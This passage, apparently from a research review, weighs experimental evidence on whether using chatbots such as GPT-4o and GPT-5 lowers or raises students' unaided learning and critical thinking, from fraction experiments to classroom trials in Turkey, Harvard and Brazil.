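Rereading a chapter makes it feel familiar, and Bjork and Bjork warn that people mistake this feeling for understanding. In one of their examples, people studied paintings by 12 artists, sometimes grouped by artist and sometimes mixed. Most learned the styles better from the mixed order, but most thought grouping had helped them more. A chatbot's clear explanation might create the same illusion, leading a student who follows every sentence to conclude wrongly that they could have written it.

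Whether this happens with AI is less certain. Some experiments found that people overrated their own knowledge after using a search engine, but Florean and colleagues note that researchers haven't always been able to replicate such findings or those on poorer memory. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that students with access to AI did not rate their knowledge any higher than students without it.

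There is some direct evidence that offloading leads to more offloading. PsyBlog's *What The Internet Is Doing To Human Memory* describes an experiment in which one group answered hard trivia questions with Google and another from memory. Both groups could then use Google for a set of easier questions. Those who had used it for the hard questions were more likely to use it again, and 30% of them didn't try to answer even one easy question from memory.

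Low confidence may be part of the reason. In experiments in *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, people's confidence in their memory predicted whether they would use information they had saved on a computer. *Offloading items from memory* cites research in which people with less confidence in their memory offloaded more, even when their confidence was unrelated to how good their memory was. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) suggest another reason, that AI gets people used to immediate answers.

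The third and fourth claims don't fit together very well. If AI makes students overrate what they know, they should feel they need less help next time. Both claims could still be true of the same student, who might feel sure they understood the French Revolution but doubt they could write 2,000 words on it alone.

The fourth claim matters most for critical thinking as a habit, but it is also the hardest to test. An hour-long experiment can show that people use Google again, but not how four years of using a chatbot in college will affect students. Florean and colleagues call concerns about long-term harm "currently mainly speculative".

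### How AI could strengthen thinking

The same theories also give reasons for optimism, because difficulty helps only learners who can overcome it. Bjork (2016) explains in *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning* that having to produce an answer becomes an undesirable difficulty if the learner lacks the knowledge to succeed. A student who has spent an hour on a proof without understanding one of its terms is probably learning very little. If it is midnight and no teaching assistant is available, an AI's explanation of the term might let the student start struggling with the proof in a useful way.

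A chatbot can also create desirable difficulties. A student can ask for ten questions on a chapter, answer them from memory and find out at once which answers were wrong. Bjork and Bjork report that self-testing can improve long-term memory far more than rereading, even without feedback, and that it shows students what they haven't understood. So feedback from a chatbot could correct the overconfidence that its explanations might cause.

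In Chi and Wylie's interactive mode, a learner's partner can be a computer, provided that the learner contributes ideas too. They think human tutors are effective largely because tutors prompt students to work things out, for example by giving a hint or asking "what else". When one partner supplies most of the ideas and the other merely agrees, the one doing the talking may learn more. An ordinary chatbot usually does most of the talking, so a student who wants a real dialogue may have to ask it to say less.

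AI could also leave more time for study. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, students with AI spent a smaller share of their learning time on writing, by about 5 percentage points, and a larger share on reading and searching, by 4 points. That helps if the writing was mostly typing and tidying sentences, but it may not if students work out what they think by writing, as some professors in the January 2026 survey believed.

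People don't necessarily check a source just because it could be wrong. This weakens the most hopeful argument for critical thinking, which is that chatbots' mistakes give students practice in checking. Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019) let people save information for a memory task and then secretly changed what they had saved. People rarely noticed, and often came to remember the inserted items as real. The participants had good reason to trust their own notes, so students who know that chatbots invent references may be more alert. Still, students probably need a reason to look for errors, such as marks for finding them.

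### The calculator comparison

A common reply to these worries is that calculators didn't ruin mathematics. The comparison is partly right, because a tool that takes over a routine step can free people to think about something else. Grinschgl and colleagues cite studies in which people did better on a later, unrelated task after offloading information they no longer needed.

A calculator performs only the operation its user chooses, so a student with a word problem still has to decide what to divide by what. Chi and Wylie similarly classify putting numbers into a familiar formula as only active problem-solving, and rethinking the problem or deriving an equation again as constructive. A calculator does some of the active work, and a chatbot can do both kinds.

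Calculators and chatbots also differ in how much checking they require. A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, so people can safely use one even if they have forgotten long division. A chatbot can make a plausible mistake in an argument, and catching it takes the skill that the student may have stopped practising. As chatbots improve, they will make fewer mistakes, but students will also have less reason to look for the ones that remain.

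A chatbot can do some of the reasoning in nearly all of a student's courses, whereas a student who did all arithmetic on a calculator would still practise reasoning in other courses, for example by writing a history essay.

Satellite navigation is a closer comparison, because it plans the route as well as doing the calculations. Florean and colleagues cite evidence that people who use it pay less attention to their surroundings and find their way less well without it. They also cite research suggesting that navigation aids designed to teach people the layout of a place can improve navigation while preserving spatial memory. If chatbots are similar, their effect on thinking will depend partly on whether their designers and users want them to teach.

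### A model of tutoring and delegating

Contractor and Reyes combine the harmful and helpful effects in one model. A student has to learn about a topic and write an essay on it, and chooses how much effort to put into study (reading and searching) and how much into writing. Both produce knowledge:

knowledge = a × study + b × writing

Here a and b are the amounts learned per unit of effort. The student values each unit of knowledge for its own sake, by an amount v. Knowledge also improves the essay, by an amount p per unit, and the student values essay quality by an amount g, which includes the mark. A unit of knowledge is therefore worth v + p × g to the student, who keeps studying until a little more would cost more effort than it is worth:

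study = e × (v + p × g) × a

The symbol e is larger for students who find effort easier.

When AI acts as a tutor, it raises the amount a student learns per unit of study from a to a + t, because the student can ask about a confusing paragraph. The student also studies more, since the same effort now produces more learning.

When AI writes the essay, the student's knowledge no longer affects the quality of what they hand in. The p × g disappears, leaving:

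study = e × v × (a + t)

The student also has less reason to write, although taking notes may still be worthwhile. Before AI, even students who cared only about the mark had to learn something, because a good mark required reading and writing. With AI, v is close to zero for those students, and they put almost no effort into studying.

The model also implies that a student may delegate an essay even if the AI would write it somewhat worse than they would, because delegating saves time and effort.

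An example with invented numbers shows how the two uses can combine in one class. Suppose each unit of writing produces one unit of knowledge.

| Student | Study | Learned per unit of study | Writing | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| AI as tutor | 7 | 1.4 | 3 | 12.8 |
| AI as writer | 4 | 1.4 | 0 | 5.6 |

The example simplifies the model, in which tutoring leaves writing effort unchanged and students who delegate still write a little. If everyone in the class uses AI in one of these two ways, and a share s of them delegate, then:

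class average = 12.8 − 7.2 × s

The average falls below 10, the level without AI, once s, the share of students who delegate, exceeds 2.8 ÷ 7.2, or about 39%. The average is about 11.4 if a fifth of the class delegates and 9.2 if half do. So if two colleges gave their students the same chatbot, the average could rise at one and fall at the other, depending on how many students delegate.

The 39% threshold depends on the example's invented numbers. If students who delegate also do one unit of writing, it rises to about 45%. If the tutor is less helpful, so that a unit of study yields 1.2 instead of 1.4, it drops to about 21%. But the example shows why it matters how many students delegate. In the Dartmouth survey's national sample, 23% of students said they drafted essays with AI and 54% said their peers did. In this class, the average would be above 10 if 23% of students delegated and below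 10 if 54% did.

An average can also hide a lot of harm. If 39% of the students in this class delegate, the class does as well on average as it would without AI, but those students learn 44% less and the others 28% more. A professor who looked only at the average score on an unaided exam would conclude that AI had made no difference.

### What would prove each account wrong

Researchers could test the case for harm by having a random half of a class delegate their essays to AI for a term while the other half wrote their own. If both halves did equally well on a test without AI a month later, delegating wouldn't have caused the expected loss, at least in the skills the test measured. If students who were free to use AI as they liked improved on average, that wouldn't refute the case for harm, since the benefits of good tutoring could have outweighed the damage from delegating. The claim about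 repeated offloading would be wrong if, after a year with AI, students tackled problems on their own as readily as students who hadn't used it.

The case that AI benefits students would fail if those who used it only for explanations and feedback learned no more in the same time than students with a textbook and a search engine. It would also be in doubt if they learned more at first but lost their lead within a few weeks.

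The tutor-and-delegation model is harder to refute, because anyone who has seen the results can attribute a rise in scores to tutoring and a fall to delegation. A fair test would assign students at random to delegate to AI or use it as a tutor, since the model implies that students who choose to delegate and those who choose to ask for explanations may already differ in how much they care about learning. If the students told to delegate learned as much as those told to use AI as a tutor, the model would be wrong.

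Even a result that supported the model wouldn't settle whether the faculty's forecast is right, because "knowledge" in the model means knowledge of the assigned topic. A student could learn more about carbon capture from a chatbot while getting less practice at judging whether a claim about it is true. To detect that, researchers would have to test how well students weigh unfamiliar evidence without AI, as well as what they remember.

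## Short experiments that test people after the AI is taken away

To find out whether AI changes what people can do, researchers have to choose at random who gets it, then test everyone unaided. Random assignment makes the two groups roughly similar in ability, workload and interest, and in traits nobody thought to measure. If the groups are large and their later scores differ, AI is the most likely cause.

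A well-run experiment with a few hundred people can provide better evidence about cause than a survey of 95,000, because a survey involves neither random assignment nor a test without AI.

Random assignment makes groups comparable only if they stay as assigned. If more weak students leave one group than the other, the comparison is no longer fair.

### Fractions and reading with GPT-5

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 people in the US, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each experiment, one group practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar and a control group practised without AI. Everyone then answered the same three questions unaided.

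The first experiment used fraction problems, from easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3 to longer ones such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. GPT-5 had each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Participants saw the correct solution after entering a wrong answer, and they could skip problems. After 12 problems, participants lost access to GPT-5. On the last three, the people who had practised with it solved 57%, while the control group solved 74%. The GPT-5 group also skipped more of these problems, 20% against 11%.

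This experiment had a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues point out. They excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, to remove those who couldn't do basic fractions. But people with GPT-5 could solve enough problems by copying its answers. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group.

The flaw could account for the entire gap. Suppose that the people left out would have solved 10% of the last three problems. Putting them back gives:

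control group = (120 × 74% + 43 × 10%) ÷ 163 ≈ 57%

AI group = (185 × 57% + 6 × 10%) ÷ 191 ≈ 56%

The repeat, with 667 new people, is much more trustworthy. Everyone first tried three easy problems alone, and Liu and colleagues used the results to decide whom to exclude, which removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. This time the control group also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions to the three easy problems and disappeared when GPT-5 did. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, a difference of about one problem for every five or six people. The gap was similar, 78% against 85%, among people who had got all three easy problems right.

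In the repeat, the AI group skipped 10% of the final problems and the control group skipped 7%. This difference was not statistically significant. If AI had no effect on skipping, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 24% of the time. The repeat supports the claim that people do worse after practising with AI, but it is weak evidence that they give up more easily.

The third experiment comes closest to testing critical thinking. For each question, people read two short texts and had to work out how the writer of one would respond to the other. In one question, an analyst predicts that a new bus lane will slow commuters down in its first year, and two economists argue that such studies stop too soon. The right answer is that the economists would want to know whether the delays last. After five practice questions, people who had used GPT-5 answered 76% of the final three correctly,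 compared with 89% for the control group.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group | Effect on solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, flawed | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | −0.45 SD |
| Fractions, repeat | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | −0.20 SD |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | −0.42 SD |

Skipped problems counted as unsolved, so some of the gap in solving arose because the AI groups skipped more problems. In all three experiments, skipping could explain at most about half of the gap (9 of 17 points, 3 of 6, and 7 of 13). The AI groups also answered a larger share of the problems they attempted incorrectly.

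### The people who asked for answers

At the end of the repeat experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used GPT-5 mainly to get answers, 27% said they had mainly asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they hadn't used it. Those who had mainly sought answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints and 89% for those who didn't use the AI. All three groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start.

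People chose how to use GPT-5 rather than being randomly assigned, so comparing these groups can't establish that asking for answers does the damage or that asking for hints is harmless. The non-users practised without AI, just as the control group did, yet they scored 12 points higher. Most of that difference must come from the kind of person who chooses not to use AI when it is available. The answer-seekers' low score may also partly reflect the kind of person who asks AI for answers.

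A rough correction is to assume that 12% of the control group would also have ignored the AI and scored 89%. The rest of the control group must then have averaged about 75%, compared with about 68% for the people who did use GPT-5. Using it therefore probably lowered their scores by about 7 points on average, although this calculation can't separate the effect of getting answers from the effect of getting hints.

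The 61% may also be higher than it would be in a course, because Liu and colleagues encouraged people to use the AI and, when they repeated the experiment, told them they could ask it for "hints, answers, or solutions".

### Sudden removal, no rewards and 15 minutes

Participants lost access to GPT-5 without warning, although the instructions had said it would be unavailable for some unspecified problems. People who had got used to typing "answer?" may have been annoyed, or may have decided that three more problems weren't worth doing, and either reaction could pass within minutes. The control groups in the repeat and the reading experiment also lost a sidebar, but it held only a page of tips, so their loss was hardly comparable to losing a tool that could do the work for them.

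Participants earned no more for correct answers, so they could skip questions to save time without losing pay. Students in an exam have a much stronger reason to try, so the effect on them might be smaller. But an unrewarded test may be a better guide to people's habits. People are rarely rewarded for checking whether a news story is true, and if AI makes them less willing to check, an exam could easily fail to detect that.

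The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the unaided questions came straight afterwards. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use. The control group probably did better because they had just warmed up on 11 or 12 problems and most of the AI group hadn't, since 15 minutes with a chatbot surely can't erase an adult's knowledge of fractions. One of the three final fraction problems even repeated a practice problem. If that explanation is right, the experiments measured missed practice, which would still matter a great deal to a student who missed four years of it.

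The two groups also received slightly different advice. In the repeat, the instructions told the control group to take their time and recommended pen and paper, but didn't tell the AI group to do either. In the reading experiment, the control group's sidebar warned that wrong answers are often partly correct, which is useful to know on this kind of test. These differences are small, but they might explain part of a gap of only 6 points.

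### An unfamiliar topic, with a second test a week later

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite. In spring 2025 they gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury, a selective college in Vermont, up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. For each time slot, they randomly chose which of two computer labs could use AI. Students in that lab had GPT-4o open in a browser tab. Students in the other lab could search the web and read Wikipedia but not use AI. Two supervisors in each room watched for cheating.

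All students then took a five-question test without any aids. About a week later they took a ten-question test and wrote another essay on the same topic, again unaided. They didn't know there would be more tests, and only 5% had looked anything up in the meantime.

| Outcome | Advantage of the AI group | Chance of a gap this large if AI had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test straight afterwards | 0.28 SD | 2% |
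| Test a week later | 0.21 SD | 7% |
| Essay written with AI allowed | 0.34 SD | 2% |
| Unaided essay a week later | 0.24 SD | 8% |

Both results from a week later fall just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. But the AI group scored higher on every test, by between a third and half of a question, and the table shows no losses like those that Liu and colleagues found.

These figures average over everyone who was allowed to use AI, including the roughly 30% who never opened it. For students who used AI because they were allowed to, Contractor and Reyes estimate larger test gains of 0.41 SD at first and 0.30 SD a week later.

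Cheating probably inflated the first test result. About 1% of the control group later admitted to using unauthorised help on that test, and the figure for the AI group was almost 10 percentage points higher. Leaving out everyone who admitted it cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. On the test a week later, supervisors caught nobody cheating and nobody admitted to it, so that test's gain of 0.21 SD is more reliable.

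How much these tests reveal about critical thinking is debatable. The multiple-choice questions covered facts and concepts, but the essays required more, such as explaining which obstacle to carbon capture is the most important and why. A week later, the AI group's biggest advantage in the essays was in the use of evidence and examples (0.35 SD). The group may have become better at supporting an argument, or may only have remembered more about carbon capture.

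Students who hadn't been allowed AI greatly overestimated its effect. They thought it would have raised their score on the later test by about 25 percentage points, but the actual gain was 3.9. Students who had been allowed it guessed 3 points. People who haven't recently used a tool for a particular task can be badly wrong about how it affects learning.

### Seven students who delegated

Contractor and Reyes also report that the benefits faded for students who had AI do the writing. A research assistant read the ChatGPT logs and sorted the users into those who had worked with the AI, for example by having it explain concepts, and those who had it write text for them. The next table compares each group with all the students who weren't allowed AI.

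| How students used AI | Students | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay, same day | Essay, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 46 | +0.34 SD | +0.24 SD | +0.09 SD | +0.23 SD |
| Some of both | 20 | +0.58 SD | +0.28 SD | +0.89 SD | +0.25 SD |
| Delegating | 7 | +0.29 SD | −0.24 SD | +1.50 SD | −0.14 SD |

Only seven students delegated, which is 9% of the 75 who used AI. The other 32 of the 107 students allowed to use it never did. The delegating group's result on the later test is compatible with anything from a loss of about 1 SD to a gain of about half an SD. Five of the seven were men, and the group started out knowing more about their topic than the other students did.

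GPT-4o wrote most of the text in these students' first essays, so it is no surprise that their essays were worse, by a statistically significant amount, when they had to write their own a week later. The students who both had AI write for them and asked it for explanations are arguably more interesting, because a week later they seem to have retained as much as the students who only asked for explanations.

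How the delegating group compares with the control group depends heavily on how users are sorted. In an earlier version of the paper, from July 2026, Contractor and Reyes had an AI model label the conversations, and it put 32% of users in the delegating group. Those students were still 0.19 SD ahead of the control group on the later test, but with the October labels the delegating group is behind. In both versions, the delegating group's advantage in essay quality disappears.

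The two versions also differ on essays in general. In the July version, the AI group's essays weren't significantly better overall in either session, and the only clear gains were in the unaided essay's style and relevance. In the October version, the AI group had a clear overall advantage on the first essay, and its gains on the unaided essay were in style and the use of evidence. The estimated gain in the unaided essay's overall quality changed little, from 0.20 to 0.24 SD. The results may have changed because the October analysis excludes 23 graders who failed a check of whether they understood the task. The gain on the later test shrank from 0.27 SD in July to 0.21 SD in October.

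### Why one study found a loss and the other a gain

The tasks called for different kinds of help. Most adults once learned the rules for fractions, so they needed practice, and GPT-5 let them avoid it. The Middlebury students knew almost nothing about their topics and needed explanations, which GPT-4o could give them.

This can't be the whole answer, because people can also learn less when they use AI on something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin studied programmers learning to use a library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. According to Contractor and Reyes, those who used an AI assistant scored substantially worse on a later test without it. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain the code it had generated did better than those who delegated the work or kept asking it to fix errors. The sample was small, and the programmers chose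 how to use the assistant, so comparing these groups has the same weakness as comparing answer-seekers with hint-seekers.

The share of people who delegated is a more convincing explanation. In the repeat of the fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group mainly wanted answers. At Middlebury, 25% of the students allowed to use AI (27 of 107) had it write some or all of their essay. Under the tutor-and-delegation model, in which tutoring helps and delegating hurts, a difference this large could turn an average gain into an average loss.

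The experiments also gave people different reasons to delegate. Prolific participants received a flat fee, so the sooner they finished, the more they earned per hour. The Middlebury students had to stay in the lab for at least 50 minutes, so they had less reason to rush. They earned a lottery ticket for each correct answer, with 30 prizes of $100. But they also earned tickets for the quality of their essays, which gave them some reason to let GPT-4o do the writing.

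Students in both Middlebury groups had nowhere else to go, so they spent about 33 minutes on the task. The gain therefore shows that students can learn more in a given half-hour with AI, but a student at home who finishes an essay in ten minutes may not spend the other twenty studying. Contractor and Reyes make the same point and don't conclude that widespread AI use will raise learning overall.

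The Middlebury students showed a larger gain immediately than a week later, so the delay before the test explains less than one might expect. How the AI was taken away may matter more. The Middlebury students finished their essays before taking a separate test, whereas the Prolific participants lost GPT-5 partway through a series of similar problems.

Researchers could find out which of these differences matters by changing one at a time. They could start by repeating the fractions experiment with a fixed practice time and payment for correct answers.

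Contractor and Reyes summarise two experiments that avoided self-selection by randomising how people used AI. Hou and colleagues (2026) had 95 undergraduates review construction engineering. Those who used AI with a structured set of prompts scored 0.86 SD higher on an unaided test than those who had only lecture slides, while those who used AI without guidance scored 0.09 SD higher. But when Franco and colleagues (2026) taught Esperanto to 572 students in Nottingham, brief written advice on using ChatGPT to learn made students paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores. Perhaps brief advice is too easy to ignore and students need a procedure to follow.

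Other experiments have also found both losses and gains. Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 SD across 14 other experiments that tested students without AI, some of them lasting weeks, but individual results range from clear losses to large gains. They counted only experiments on students, not on Prolific participants.

### Brain recordings during essay writing

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) may have attracted the most press attention of these studies, but it is much weaker evidence. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The participants were mostly students at five universities in the Boston area, and the AI was GPT-4o, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Each person wrote three essays under the same condition. In a fourth session,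 18 of them swapped conditions, so those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it.

Kosmyna and colleagues recorded brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical signals through sensors on the scalp. Connectivity, meaning how closely the signals at different sensors were related, was weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group without tools. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them minutes later.

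These results mostly describe people while they were using AI. Someone who lets ChatGPT write an essay will naturally do less mental work on it and remember less of its wording. The researchers took the AI away only in the fourth session. The former ChatGPT users then showed weaker connectivity in some frequency bands, which the researchers interpreted as "under-engagement". The groups in that session averaged nine people.

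Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in their *Comment on* the study, calculate that it needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They list other problems too:

- The number of "significant connections" shows where one group's signals were more strongly linked than another's. It doesn't show how active anyone's brain was.
- The researchers may have run up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data, and it isn't clear that they fully corrected for the false alarms that so many tests produce.
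- In the fourth session, people wrote on topics they had already written about, and there was no comparison group that kept the same tool.
- The results section and the discussion give opposite accounts of which group quoted more accurately in that session.

Stanković and colleagues' strongest point concerns the search engine group, who could quote their essays as well as people who had used no tools. If relying on any outside aid built up what Kosmyna and colleagues call "cognitive debt", the search engine group should have done somewhat worse. Stanković and colleagues also doubt that quoting a sentence is a good test of learning, since a person can understand an argument without remembering its exact words.

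Kosmyna and Hauptmann list several limits on their project page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), including the small local sample and the focus on a single task, and ask readers to treat the conclusions as preliminary. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* also reported scientists' warnings against reading too much into the study. The study gives some reason to think that people put less effort into an essay when ChatGPT helps, but it can't show that they become worse at thinking.

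### What a newer model might change

Liu and colleagues used GPT-5, while the Middlebury and brain-recording studies used the older GPT-4o. A newer model would probably make little difference in the fractions experiments, because GPT-5 already had the correct solutions and gave them on request. A model that withheld the answer until people had tried the problem might make a large difference, but Liu and colleagues call this an open question.

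The Middlebury result is more likely to depend on the model. Newer models explain things better and make fewer mistakes, which should help students who ask questions. But they also write better essays, which makes it more tempting to hand one in. GPT-4o already lifted the seven delegators' first essays 1.5 SD above the control group's average. With a newer model, more than seven students might have delegated.

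## Trials in real courses and tests of critical thinking

Trials in real courses are closer to ordinary college work than laboratory experiments are, because the students have grades at stake and often have weeks to use AI, well or badly. But most of these trials measured how well students learned the course material, while the faculty's forecast was about critical thinking, which researchers test differently. Students' scores on critical thinking tests before ChatGPT give a baseline for measuring any decline.

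### Documents, multiple choice and essays

The Collegiate Learning Assessment (CLA) uses performance tasks, in which a student receives a set of documents about a realistic problem and writes a recommendation. In a well-known example, the student advises a company on whether to buy a small plane after one of the same model has crashed. The current version, the CLA+, covers critical thinking, problem solving and written communication, according to the Conversable Economist blog post *Higher Education and Critical Thinking* (2022). Because the answer is written, a student who reasons well but writes badly can lose marks.

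*Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (Zahra, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal as a standardised test of inference, recognising assumptions, deduction, interpretation and evaluating arguments. For example, students might read that a manager wants to hire more graduates because the firm needs better writers, then decide whether the manager is assuming that graduates write better. Tests like this are quick to score, but they only require students to judge someone else's reasoning. Critics of another test, the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, doubt that its formal logic questions capture the messier reasoning that real situations require.

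In the Ennis-Weir Critical Thinking Essay Test, students build an argument themselves, and teachers can score ordinary coursework with a rubric such as AAC&U's. *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026) notes that this kind of writing is hard to score objectively, partly because people disagree about the details of critical thinking.

A chatbot could complete any of these tests, so they measure a student's own thinking only if someone supervises the student. They are also a weak measure of whether students habitually think critically, because critical thinking skills correlate only moderately with the disposition to use them, according to research that Zahra and colleagues cite.

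### How much students gained before ChatGPT

Soundar-Shah and Kestigian write that at least 45% of students were not measurably better after two years of college. That figure comes from *Academically Adrift*, a 2011 book by the sociologists Richard Arum and Josipa Roksa, who relied mainly on the CLA. Richard Shavelson also used CLA data and found that seniors at a number of colleges did notably better than first-year students.

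A student who isn't measurably better may still have improved, because a single test score depends partly on luck. Suppose every student improves by 0.3 SD, and that luck typically moves each score by 0.4 SD in either direction. The luck in the difference between two scores is then:

√(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57 SD

About 30% of students would score lower the second time, even though all of them had improved. Averages over many students are more reliable, because most of the luck cancels out.

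In *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), Huber and Kuncel combined 71 research reports published over 48 years. According to the American Educational Research Association's *Study Snapshot*, they estimated that four years of college would take a student from the 50th percentile to the 72nd. That is a gain of about 0.58 SD if scores are normally distributed. Students' disposition to think critically also improved substantially. These results are more encouraging than Arum and Roksa's but compatible with them, since a good average gain over four years can include many students who gained little in the first two.

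The 0.58 SD gain is the best available baseline, but some of it may not be due to college. Slate Star Codex's *College And Critical Thinking* (2015) criticizes most studies of whether college improves critical thinking for having no control group, since the students might have improved just by getting older. A control group matters less for detecting a decline, because if students with AI gained only 0.3 SD in four years, something would have changed, though researchers would still have to find out what.

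The gains were already shrinking over the 48 years, so AI wouldn't be the only possible explanation for a smaller gain among students who started college after 2022. Huber and Kuncel suggest that students may have been arriving with better skills, leaving less to gain, or that colleges may have been admitting more students who weren't ready to learn those skills.

A decline would be hard to detect early. Spread evenly over four years, the baseline gain of 0.58 SD is about 0.15 SD a year. If AI removed a third of that gain, the loss would be about 0.05 SD after one year and 0.19 SD by graduation. To have an 80% chance of detecting the loss, a researcher would need more than 6,000 students in each group after one year, but only about 420 after four.

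Huber and Kuncel's results cast doubt on whether teaching critical thinking directly, as Soundar-Shah and Kestigian recommend, can offset the effects of AI. They found that adding instruction in general critical thinking did not produce larger long-run gains, and that nursing students, whose programmes stress the skill, gained no more than others. Zahra and colleagues cite other meta-analyses in which explicit teaching did produce gains, although transferring those gains to new subjects required careful course design. Direct teaching may therefore help, but it isn't a dependable remedy.

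### An open chatbot and a guarded tutor in Turkey

The largest of the course trials took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for nearly 1,000 students in about fifty maths classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised it and then took an exam without notes or laptops. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

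The researchers varied only what students could use during the practice period. Some classes had their books and notes, while others had a chat window like ChatGPT's, running on GPT-4. A third group had GPT-4 with safeguards. Teachers had supplied the correct solutions and notes on common mistakes, and the model was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer.

| Tool during practice | Practice score compared with books and notes | Exam score compared with books and notes |
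|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The 17% drop with the open chatbot was only about 5 percentage points, because the exam was hard and students with only books and notes averaged 32% of the available marks. The loss was about 0.2 SD, similar to that in the repeat of Liu and colleagues' fractions experiment.

The open chatbot was also right only 51% of the time when asked "What is the answer?", the students' most common message. Its mistakes might have caused the loss, but Bastani and colleagues found little sign of this. Each exam problem resembled a practice problem. Errors in the chatbot's method, by far the more common kind, badly lowered students' scores on the practice problems but had no clear effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. The researchers concluded that students had mainly used the chatbot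 as a crutch. If so, a newer model that always got the answer right wouldn't prevent the loss.

Students who used the guarded tutor, which is often held up as the solution, did no better on the exam than students with a textbook, despite more than doubling their practice scores. They believed they had done significantly better. Students who used the open chatbot did worse and didn't notice. A teacher who judged either tool by the practice work, or by asking the students, would have greatly overestimated it.

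The participants were school pupils who answered maths problems shortly after practising similar ones. The trial is strong evidence that unrestricted help can reduce what students learn from practice, but it doesn't show how that help affects their judgement of evidence, or how they would have adapted after a year of such exams.

### A physics tutor at Harvard

In a trial with 194 Harvard students in autumn 2023, students did better with a carefully built AI tutor than in a good class. Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and their colleagues taught two lessons in an introductory physics course. In the first week, half the students attended class while the others worked with the tutor in their rooms, and the groups swapped in the second week. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reported preliminary average test scores of 4.4 after the AI lessons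 and 3.6 after the classes. Students' gains from their starting level were about twice as large with the tutor.

Kestin had programmed the tutor to keep its replies to a few sentences, reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try a problem before seeing the answer. The tutor also had the correct solutions. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* adds that someone supervised the sessions over Zoom, so students couldn't lose focus or put off the work until late at night.

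The Turkish tutor had similar safeguards but produced no gain on the exam. One likely reason is that the Turkish students had already had the lesson and needed practice, which they could get from a textbook. The Harvard students were learning about surface tension and fluid flow for the first time, and the tutor let each of them work at their own pace. Kestin told KQED that the tutor also showed promise as a homework assistant on basic problems, but not on advanced ones.

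The Harvard trial compared an AI lesson with a class, so it doesn't show whether students who attend the class should also have a chatbot for their homework. It tested students on physics, and only at the end of each lesson. Kestin hopes that using the tutor to introduce topics would free class time for more demanding work. That could well benefit critical thinking, depending on what professors did with the time.

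### A surprise test after 45 days

In a trial in Brazil for *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), André Barcaui gave 120 business students two weeks to research a topic in artificial intelligence and prepare a ten-minute presentation. Half, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT however they liked. The others had course notes, textbooks, library databases and ordinary web searches. About 45 days later, 85 of the students took a surprise multiple-choice test. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the other group 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 SD.

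The ChatGPT group spent 3.2 hours preparing, and the others spent 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap in scores shrank from 1.1 points out of ten to 0.65. At Middlebury, where students with and without AI had to spend about the same time on the task, the AI group learned more. So at least part of the harm to learning probably comes from students spending less time studying.

Several weaknesses make the size of this effect doubtful:

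- Nobody checked whether the group without AI kept away from it, although secret use would probably have made the gap look smaller.
- Thirty-five students never took the test. Similar numbers dropped out of each group, but the ones who stayed may still have differed.
- Each student researched one topic, while the test drew evenly on all of them. Many questions may therefore have covered material that a student had met only in classmates' presentations, if at all.
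- There was no test at the start of the 45 days. Barcaui's graph of faster forgetting in the ChatGPT group assumes that both groups began at 100%, so the data can't separate forgetting faster from learning less in the first place.

### An average of zero

Some studies find no overall difference, but that result can hide differences between students who use AI in different ways. *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026), the Esperanto laboratory experiment with 572 students, found that students who could use AI did about as well on an unaided exam as students who could only browse the web. However, those who pasted practice questions into the chatbot got through more questions and then did worse on the exam.

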